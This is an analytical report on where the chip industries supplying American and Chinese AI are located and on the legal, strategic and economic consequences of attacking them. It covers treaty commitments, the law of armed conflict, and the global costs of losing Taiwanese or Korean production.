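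How developers use their chips is some evidence that experiments matter. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into research and experiments rather than the final training of its models. A company would be unlikely to devote so much compute to experiments if its researchers could do nearly as well without them. In a shortage, though, they would drop the least useful experiments first. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* also suggests that scarcity may lead companies to put more effort into serving models efficiently. A small loss of compute might therefore slow research less than proportionally, and a large loss might slow it more.

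AI systems already do part of this research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in the fall of 2026. This measures usage, and only indirectly how much faster the researchers work. The agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so if the stock of chips stopped growing, running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments.

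Better software could loosen that limit by letting each chip run more agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference may come from newer chips that are better suited to running agents, and a country cut off from new accelerators would miss those gains. The other gains would continue, so the number of AI agents doing research could grow even on a fixed stock of chips, though more slowly than it does now.

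In two models with opposite assumptions about software, slower hardware growth delays distant goals more than near ones. Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For the harder goal of 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

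If a rival were already close to automating AI research, lost production might not slow it in time. Installed compute could grow for up to eight months after packaging stopped, and an intelligence recursion might be over by then.

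## Which countries host the bottlenecks, and what attacking them would mean

The plants that supply American AI are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, while those that supply Chinese AI are mostly in China. A Chinese strike on chip production would therefore bring at least one other country into the conflict, and an American strike would be a direct attack on a nuclear power. Either strike would take months to have an effect.

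### Where the industries are

ASML assembles its scanners in the Netherlands with mirrors and lasers from Germany. Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013, builds light sources in the United States. Each country makes parts that the other two can't, so spreading the work over three countries doesn't make the industry safer.

TSMC does nearly all its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan, though it publishes no breakdown by country. Even chips made elsewhere usually have to go there. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC had begun making one of Nvidia's leading AI chips in the United States but still had to send it to Taiwan for packaging. So an American wafer plant gives little protection against the loss of Taiwan until there is packaging nearby.

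American packaging capacity is still mostly planned. In January 2026 TSMC was applying for a permit for its first American packaging plant, according to the news service Focus Taiwan. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, executives added $100 billion to the company's planned American investment, bringing it to $265 billion. The money will pay for more wafer factories and packaging plants. They also said TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan, so the American plants will add to its Taiwanese capacity rather than replace it. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for the first American 3-nanometer output.

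Amkor, an American packaging company, may add capacity too. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). In September Amkor nearly tripled the planned clean-room space at its American site, from 33,000 to 93,000 square meters, and raised the investment to about $12 billion. We can't tell from the floor space how many AI chips the site will package, because Amkor has other customers and products.

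South Korean companies had about 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based this estimate on South Korean export statistics, a method that depends on both companies making their HBM in the country. Which of them leads hardly matters for identifying the host country, because both are South Korean. UBS, another bank, expects the two to ship 80 percent of the world's HBM in 2027, measured by memory capacity.

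Micron, the third source of HBM, supplies most of the rest. It is an American company, but it makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and the HBM packaging plant it began building in 2025 is in Singapore. A war over Taiwan would therefore put part of Micron's HBM supply at risk. South Korean HBM also depends on Taiwan, because TSMC packages most of it there. However, 권 reports that 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports in September went to Malaysia.

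Besides TSMC, Taiwan is home to six companies that build more than 90 percent of the world's AI servers, according to the online magazine Domino Theory. These companies are adding assembly plants in the United States and Mexico, but their engineers and research centers remain largely in Taiwan.

### Why the two programs are exposed differently

The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has about 15 percent, according to figures that Pham and Scholten cite and the Federal Reserve treats as uncertain. It is the American program, the larger of the two, that depends on foreign plants.

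China's AI program relies on domestic plants for its processors and, increasingly, for its memory. It also uses foreign HBM and Nvidia chips, but export controls already restrict both, so the United States can reduce that supply further without using force. Stopping domestic production by force would require attacking the Chinese mainland. China's only comparable trade measure is restricting rare earths, so a Chinese government that wanted to cut off the supply of American accelerators would otherwise have to coerce or attack the countries that help make them.

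Where chips are made affects how a country could respond if a rival stole its frontier model. China would run a stolen American model largely on chips made in China, so the United States could strike the plants only by starting a war with China. If the United States stole a Chinese model, Chinese leaders could attack the American chip supply in Taiwan or South Korea, though neither government would have taken part in the theft.

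### What the hosts' allies have promised

The Netherlands, Germany and the United States belong to NATO. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them. Each member must then help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary," which may include armed force but could be limited to sanctions or supplies. A missile strike on a Dutch factory would still be among the clearest cases the treaty could cover, and three NATO members have nuclear weapons. The Netherlands and Germany could also invoke the European Union's mutual defense clause, which obliges other members to give aid by all the means in their power.

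NATO would find it harder to respond to sabotage than to a missile strike, because its members would have to agree on who was responsible and whether the damage amounted to an armed attack. They have accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack might qualify, but they decide case by case. Political tensions could also weaken the response. Pham and Scholten describe how American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe, and how China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, courted European governments in March 2026. The strain probably matters more for joint export controls than for the response to an attack on a member's territory. Such an attack would also undo China's efforts to win Europe over.

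Under a 1953 mutual defense treaty, the United States and South Korea each recognize that an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area would endanger their own safety, and declare that they would act to meet the danger "in accordance with [their] constitutional processes." That wording leaves the form of the American response to the president and Congress. The treaty covers an attack by any outside state, although the allies have mainly planned for one by North Korea. The American troops stationed in South Korea make the promise more believable, because a large attack could easily kill some of them. The United States has a similar treaty with Japan, where Micron makes DRAM, but none with Singapore.

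Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States. The two had one until the end of 1979, but the United States ended it after recognizing the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act, an American law from the same year, commits the United States to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons and to keep its own ability to resist force against the island, but it does not oblige American forces to fight. Presidents have mostly left open whether American forces would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

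| Industry | Main host countries | American commitment to the host |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Netherlands, with German and American suppliers | NATO treaty |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | No treaty; Taiwan Relations Act |
| HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix | South Korea | 1953 defense treaty |
| DRAM for Micron's HBM | Taiwan and Japan | Treaty with Japan only |

The Taiwan Relations Act makes a weaker promise than the treaties, but it covers more kinds of action. It treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as of grave concern to the United States. A blockade that stopped TSMC's exports without firing on a plant would fall within the Act, whereas South Korea and the NATO members would have to argue that a similar action against them was an armed attack.

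American AI therefore depends most immediately on the industry with the least legal protection. American leaders might defend Taiwan because of that dependence, whatever the law requires. According to Domino Theory, American officials argue that tying Taiwan's chip industry more closely to the American economy will give Washington more reason to defend the island. Taiwan's government is wary of relying on its chip industry for protection. President Lai Ching-te argues that American support predates the industry's importance, and Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi has said, "I'm not a true believer in the silicon shield."

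### Whether AI gives China a reason to attack Taiwan

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that AI may be turning Taiwan's chip industry from a protection into a danger. They think export controls have weakened that protection, known as the silicon shield. China can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips, so it has less to lose if the factories there stop. The United States has more to lose, because its narrow lead in AI depends largely on those factories.

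They then suppose that Chinese leaders come to believe the United States is about to gain an AI advantage that China could never overcome. Attacking Taiwan could both bring the island under Beijing's control and stop the flow of chips to American developers. China would not need to capture working factories to stop the chips. This is the argument's main difference from the silicon testudo, the idea that a conqueror would gain nothing from factories that can't run without foreign suppliers.

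They think the timing adds to the danger. In August 2025, they judged that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it has that independence, cutting off Taiwan would slow American AI much less, so China has a reason to act sooner. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A Communist Party congress follows late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

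TSMC's larger American investment could shorten this window, but the packaging plants have to open first. The effect of moving production is also disputed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's reasoning implies that American plants would eventually remove one of China's motives for an attack. Pham and Scholten's warning about reshoring suggests that the move could also leave Taiwan less safe, because the United States would have less reason to defend it if it made all its own chips. Both could be right. In that case, the risk of an attack from this motive would be greatest before the American plants are ready, and the risk that Taiwan would not get the American help it expects would be greatest afterwards.

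Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give several reasons to doubt that AI would push China into war. They expect politics to remain the main consideration on Taiwan, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of recent combat experience raise doubts about its forces. Its leaders may think that talk of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at most tasks, is exaggerated. China has put much of its effort into using AI in industry and robotics, where it could gain a good deal without the best model.

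The public evidence about Chinese intentions is thin. Domino Theory recounts that in 2022 Chen Wenling, a former chief economist at a government-linked think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. Chen wanted China to take over the factories, which is a different aim from denying them to the United States. In the autumn of 2025, a day after Xi met President Trump, the Chinese embassy in Washington said online that a Chinese satellite system could observe part of Taiwan's chip industry. Domino Theory reads this as a warning about chips, though the embassy addressed it to Taiwanese separatists. Neither episode shows that Chinese leaders have considered a war to slow American AI.

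Losing chip production would reduce compute only after a delay, which also narrows the range of beliefs that would make such a war attractive. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to have superintelligence within months, stopping TSMC would come too late. If they expected it in the 2040s, they could hope to build their own chip industry first. AI would add most to the case for war if they expected a decisive American lead in perhaps one to several years and thought they couldn't catch up by other means. Even then, AI would only add to the reasons Beijing already had for wanting a war.

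### The ban on force and the right of self-defense

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits force against another state's territory or political independence. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the two exceptions in its discussion of the 2026 Iran war. The Security Council may authorize force, and a state may defend itself or another state against an armed attack. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a state planning to attack either one's AI program would have to justify the attack as self-defense.

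Building powerful AI is not an armed attack. A government might claim to be acting in advance of one, but the usual test requires a threat so immediate that there is no time for anything else. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq because it feared that Iraq would use it to build a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Attacking chip plants would be harder to justify, since they are further from any weapon than the reactor was.

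The theft of a model gives its owner a stronger grievance, but probably not a right to use force. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which considers the legality of sabotaging a rival's AI, argues that the vast majority of cyber operations, including some that disrupt or disable a system, fall below the threshold for a use of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet crossed that threshold when it damaged Iranian centrifuges, but no state has formally said so. Copying a model damages nothing, so it falls well short of Stuxnet. States have long treated the theft of secrets as spying and responded with expulsions, prosecutions and sanctions.

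A few cases are less clear. *Deterring Attacks on Big Data*, a short 2023 article, asks which attacks on data might justify an armed response, and notes that a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack triggers the right of self-defense. If someone stole a model able to design weapons or break into power grids, the harm would come from the thief's later use of it, so the right of self-defense would depend on a specific attack that the thief was about to launch. This would be so even if, as an owner might argue, lawyers should judge the theft by its consequences and such a model is more dangerous than many bombs.

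A strike on chip production would have trouble meeting that requirement. Force in self-defense has to be necessary, and cutting off new accelerators takes months to reduce a rival's compute. Destroying a memory plant would not stop a rival that was about to attack with a stolen model, and if there were enough time for the lost memory chips to matter, there would usually be time for diplomacy or sanctions as well. An attack on the data center running the model fits the legal test better, although it would still need an imminent armed attack to justify it.

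The owner could respond lawfully to the theft. A state injured by another's unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would normally break an obligation. Suspending a trade agreement could qualify. Export controls often don't need this justification, since states are generally free to refuse to sell their own technology.

### Force against a third country

The right of self-defense against one state does not include a general right to attack its trading partners. In a related 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to rebels was not in itself an armed attack, though it could be unlawful in other ways. Selling memory chips to a cloud company is much further from an armed attack than supplying weapons to rebels.

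Some governments, including the American one, claim a wider right under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a nonstate group may strike that group inside a third country whose government won't or can't stop it. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes even this use as controversial. The doctrine would not justify strikes on chip companies in the Netherlands or South Korea, because ASML and SK Hynix have not carried out armed attacks.

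The law of neutrality leads to the same conclusion once a war has begun. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war makes neutral territory inviolable. It also expressly allows a neutral government to let private companies export arms, or anything else useful to an army, to either side. South Korea could therefore stay neutral in a war between the United States and China while Samsung kept selling HBM to Nvidia. Its position would change if it joined the fighting or let American forces launch attacks from its territory.

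Iran ignored these limits when it struck Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026. According to the legal journal Just Security, attacks on targets in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that were not American military facilities "undeniably initiated" an armed conflict with both countries. By the same reasoning, an attack on a plant in South Korea or the Netherlands would put the attacker at war with the host country, whose allies could lawfully join in its defense.

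China considers Taiwan part of its territory and says that attacking it would be an internal matter, to which the UN Charter's ban on the use of force does not apply. Many international lawyers reply that the ban also protects a territory that has governed itself stably for decades, whether or not other states recognize it. Few governments recognize Taiwan as a state, so some might use the dispute over its legal status as a reason to stay out of a war. They could not do so if China struck South Korea or the Netherlands.

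### Whether a chip plant is a lawful target in war

A separate body of law governs what either side in a war may attack, no matter who started the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which neither side may attack.

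Data centers can meet this test when armed forces use them. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes that commercial data centers supporting military AI may sometimes qualify, but that the public record does not show whether the strikes on Amazon's facilities were lawful. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether those facilities served military users, civilian users or both. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the facilities supported enemy military and intelligence work. An outsider judging that claim would need to know which customers' programs were running there at the time of the strikes, and cloud companies rarely disclose this.

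A factory making processors for missiles is a traditional military objective, but a plant packaging accelerators for commercial developers contributes to military action only if the armed forces later use those accelerators, or models that run on them. A plant making HBM is one step further from military use, and one making lithography scanners is further still, since a new scanner may take more than a year to contribute to any chip. Each added step makes it harder to show that destroying the plant offers a definite military advantage at the time of the attack. An attacker could answer that AI has become central to modern warfare and that the armed forces are among the leading developers' main customers. That argument would be most convincing in a long war in which one side's government had taken over its country's AI compute.

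The United States interprets the test more broadly than most countries. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* counts as military objectives objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as industries whose exports pay for the war. The classic example is cotton, which the Confederacy exported during the American Civil War and Union forces destroyed. More recently, the United States bombed oil facilities that financed the Islamic State. Most other governments and many scholars reject this reading because nearly any profitable industry helps sustain a war, so the distinction between military and civilian objects would lose much of its meaning.

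The broad reading, which allows attacks on exports that sustain a war, would be awkward for the United States in a war over Taiwan. Domino Theory notes that TSMC's revenue in 2024 was 5.4 times Taiwan's defense budget. Few companies matter so much to the finances of the place where they are based. An American lawyer who accepted this reading would find it hard to explain why China could not treat TSMC as a target, at least on this part of the test.

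Even if a target is lawful, an attacker must take precautions to spare civilians, and may not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Engineers and technicians count as civilians. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, and leaves open whether running a data center with military customers could count as direct participation. The case for counting chipmaking is weaker, since workers in arms factories generally keep their civilian status.

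Proportionality mostly doesn't count lost income, higher prices or canceled products, however large the losses. When an attack interrupts a service, some of the harm is visible. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at a French data center that took 3.6 million web pages offline, and reports that banks in the Emirates had outages after the March strikes. Losing a memory plant wouldn't interrupt any service on the first day, but hospitals, carmakers and phone companies would run short of parts over the following months. That delay makes the damage harder for a commander to foresee and easier to leave out of the calculation.

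### What the rest of the world would lose

Most estimates of the economic damage are for a war over Taiwan, not a strike meant only to slow AI. In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson (2024) think that a major loss of chips after a forced takeover could cost the world at least as much as the Second World War did. They expect a shortage much worse than the one of 2020 and 2021 if fighting or an embargo stops Taiwan's plants. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output, including lost trade and financial turmoil as well as missing chips.

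These figures are plausible only because so many other products depend on chips. Bloomberg's estimate is more than 60 times TSMC's annual sales, which are about $160 billion at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when they came to $40.2 billion. A car or a server can't ship without its chips, even when they make up a small part of its price, so the buyer loses far more than TSMC does. The size of the gap depends on inventories, substitutes and how long the stoppage lasts, and no past shortage has been large enough to test the estimates. In 1993, and again in the helium shortage of 2026, the result was much less severe than buyers had feared. Collins and Erickson were also arguing for stronger deterrence of China, and a high estimate strengthens that case.

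The harm from a strike on a single industry would depend on which industry it hit. CoWoS-type packaging goes almost entirely into AI chips, so losing it would leave most phones and cars unaffected, provided that TSMC's wafer plants kept running. Losing those plants would affect far more products. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter, while phones brought in 22 percent, and cars, household electronics and other devices brought in most of the rest.

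Memory would be the hardest to separate from civilian life, because the plants that make DRAM for HBM make it for everything else too. According to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, Samsung and SK Hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. If Bernstein's estimates are right, HBM accounted for about $16 billion of this:

(8.7 + 7.6) ÷ (72.8 + 55.3) ≈ 13 percent

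An attacker who destroyed Korean DRAM plants to stop HBM would also stop production of about seven dollars' worth of other memory for every dollar of HBM. Some of that other memory goes to AI data centers, but it is also needed for computers and phones, whose makers were already struggling to absorb higher prices late in 2026. The lines that stack DRAM chips into HBM serve AI more exclusively, but memory companies could replace them sooner than the DRAM plants.

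Losing the scanner industry would affect consumers little at first. Existing chip plants would keep running, but prices would rise as buyers realized no new capacity was coming. After a few years, the shortage would affect everything that uses advanced chips or memory, including in neutral countries.

The political damage could last longer than the shortage. Collins and Erickson expect that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would shake Asian allies' trust in American protection, and might lead South Korea and Japan to consider acquiring nuclear weapons. An unanswered strike on South Korea would give its government a stronger reason to consider them.

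### What the attacker would lose

China would suffer badly from an attack on the plants that supply American AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by about 17 percent in the first year, compared with about 7 percent for the United States. Much of China's loss would come from lost trade with the West, which sanctions could cause even if no chip plant were damaged.

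China also buys many of its chips from the countries it would be attacking. It imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, and Taiwan and South Korea were its largest suppliers. Export controls cover only the most advanced chips. Most Chinese phone makers other than Huawei use processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm or MediaTek, and Chinese factories put Korean memory into phones, computers and servers. Many of the imported chips are re-exported inside these products, so a shortage would hurt Chinese exports and jobs as well as consumers.

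Chinese memory makers could not fill the gap. According to 박's figures, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took 87 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter and Taiwanese companies took about 3 percent, leaving at most 10 percent for China's CXMT and everyone else. Beijing could seize SK Hynix's large DRAM plant in China, but the plant would soon need foreign parts and service. China is stronger in older types of chip, but these can't replace a phone's main processor or its memory.

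The United States would face different consequences if it attacked Chinese chip plants to hold back China's AI program. American AI developers don't need chips from SMIC or CXMT, and US allies would not lose a leading-edge supplier. But many American products contain older types of chips made in China, and China could stop all rare earth exports. Chinese forces could also retaliate against Taiwan, which could cut off the main source of accelerators for the American AI program, the larger of the two.
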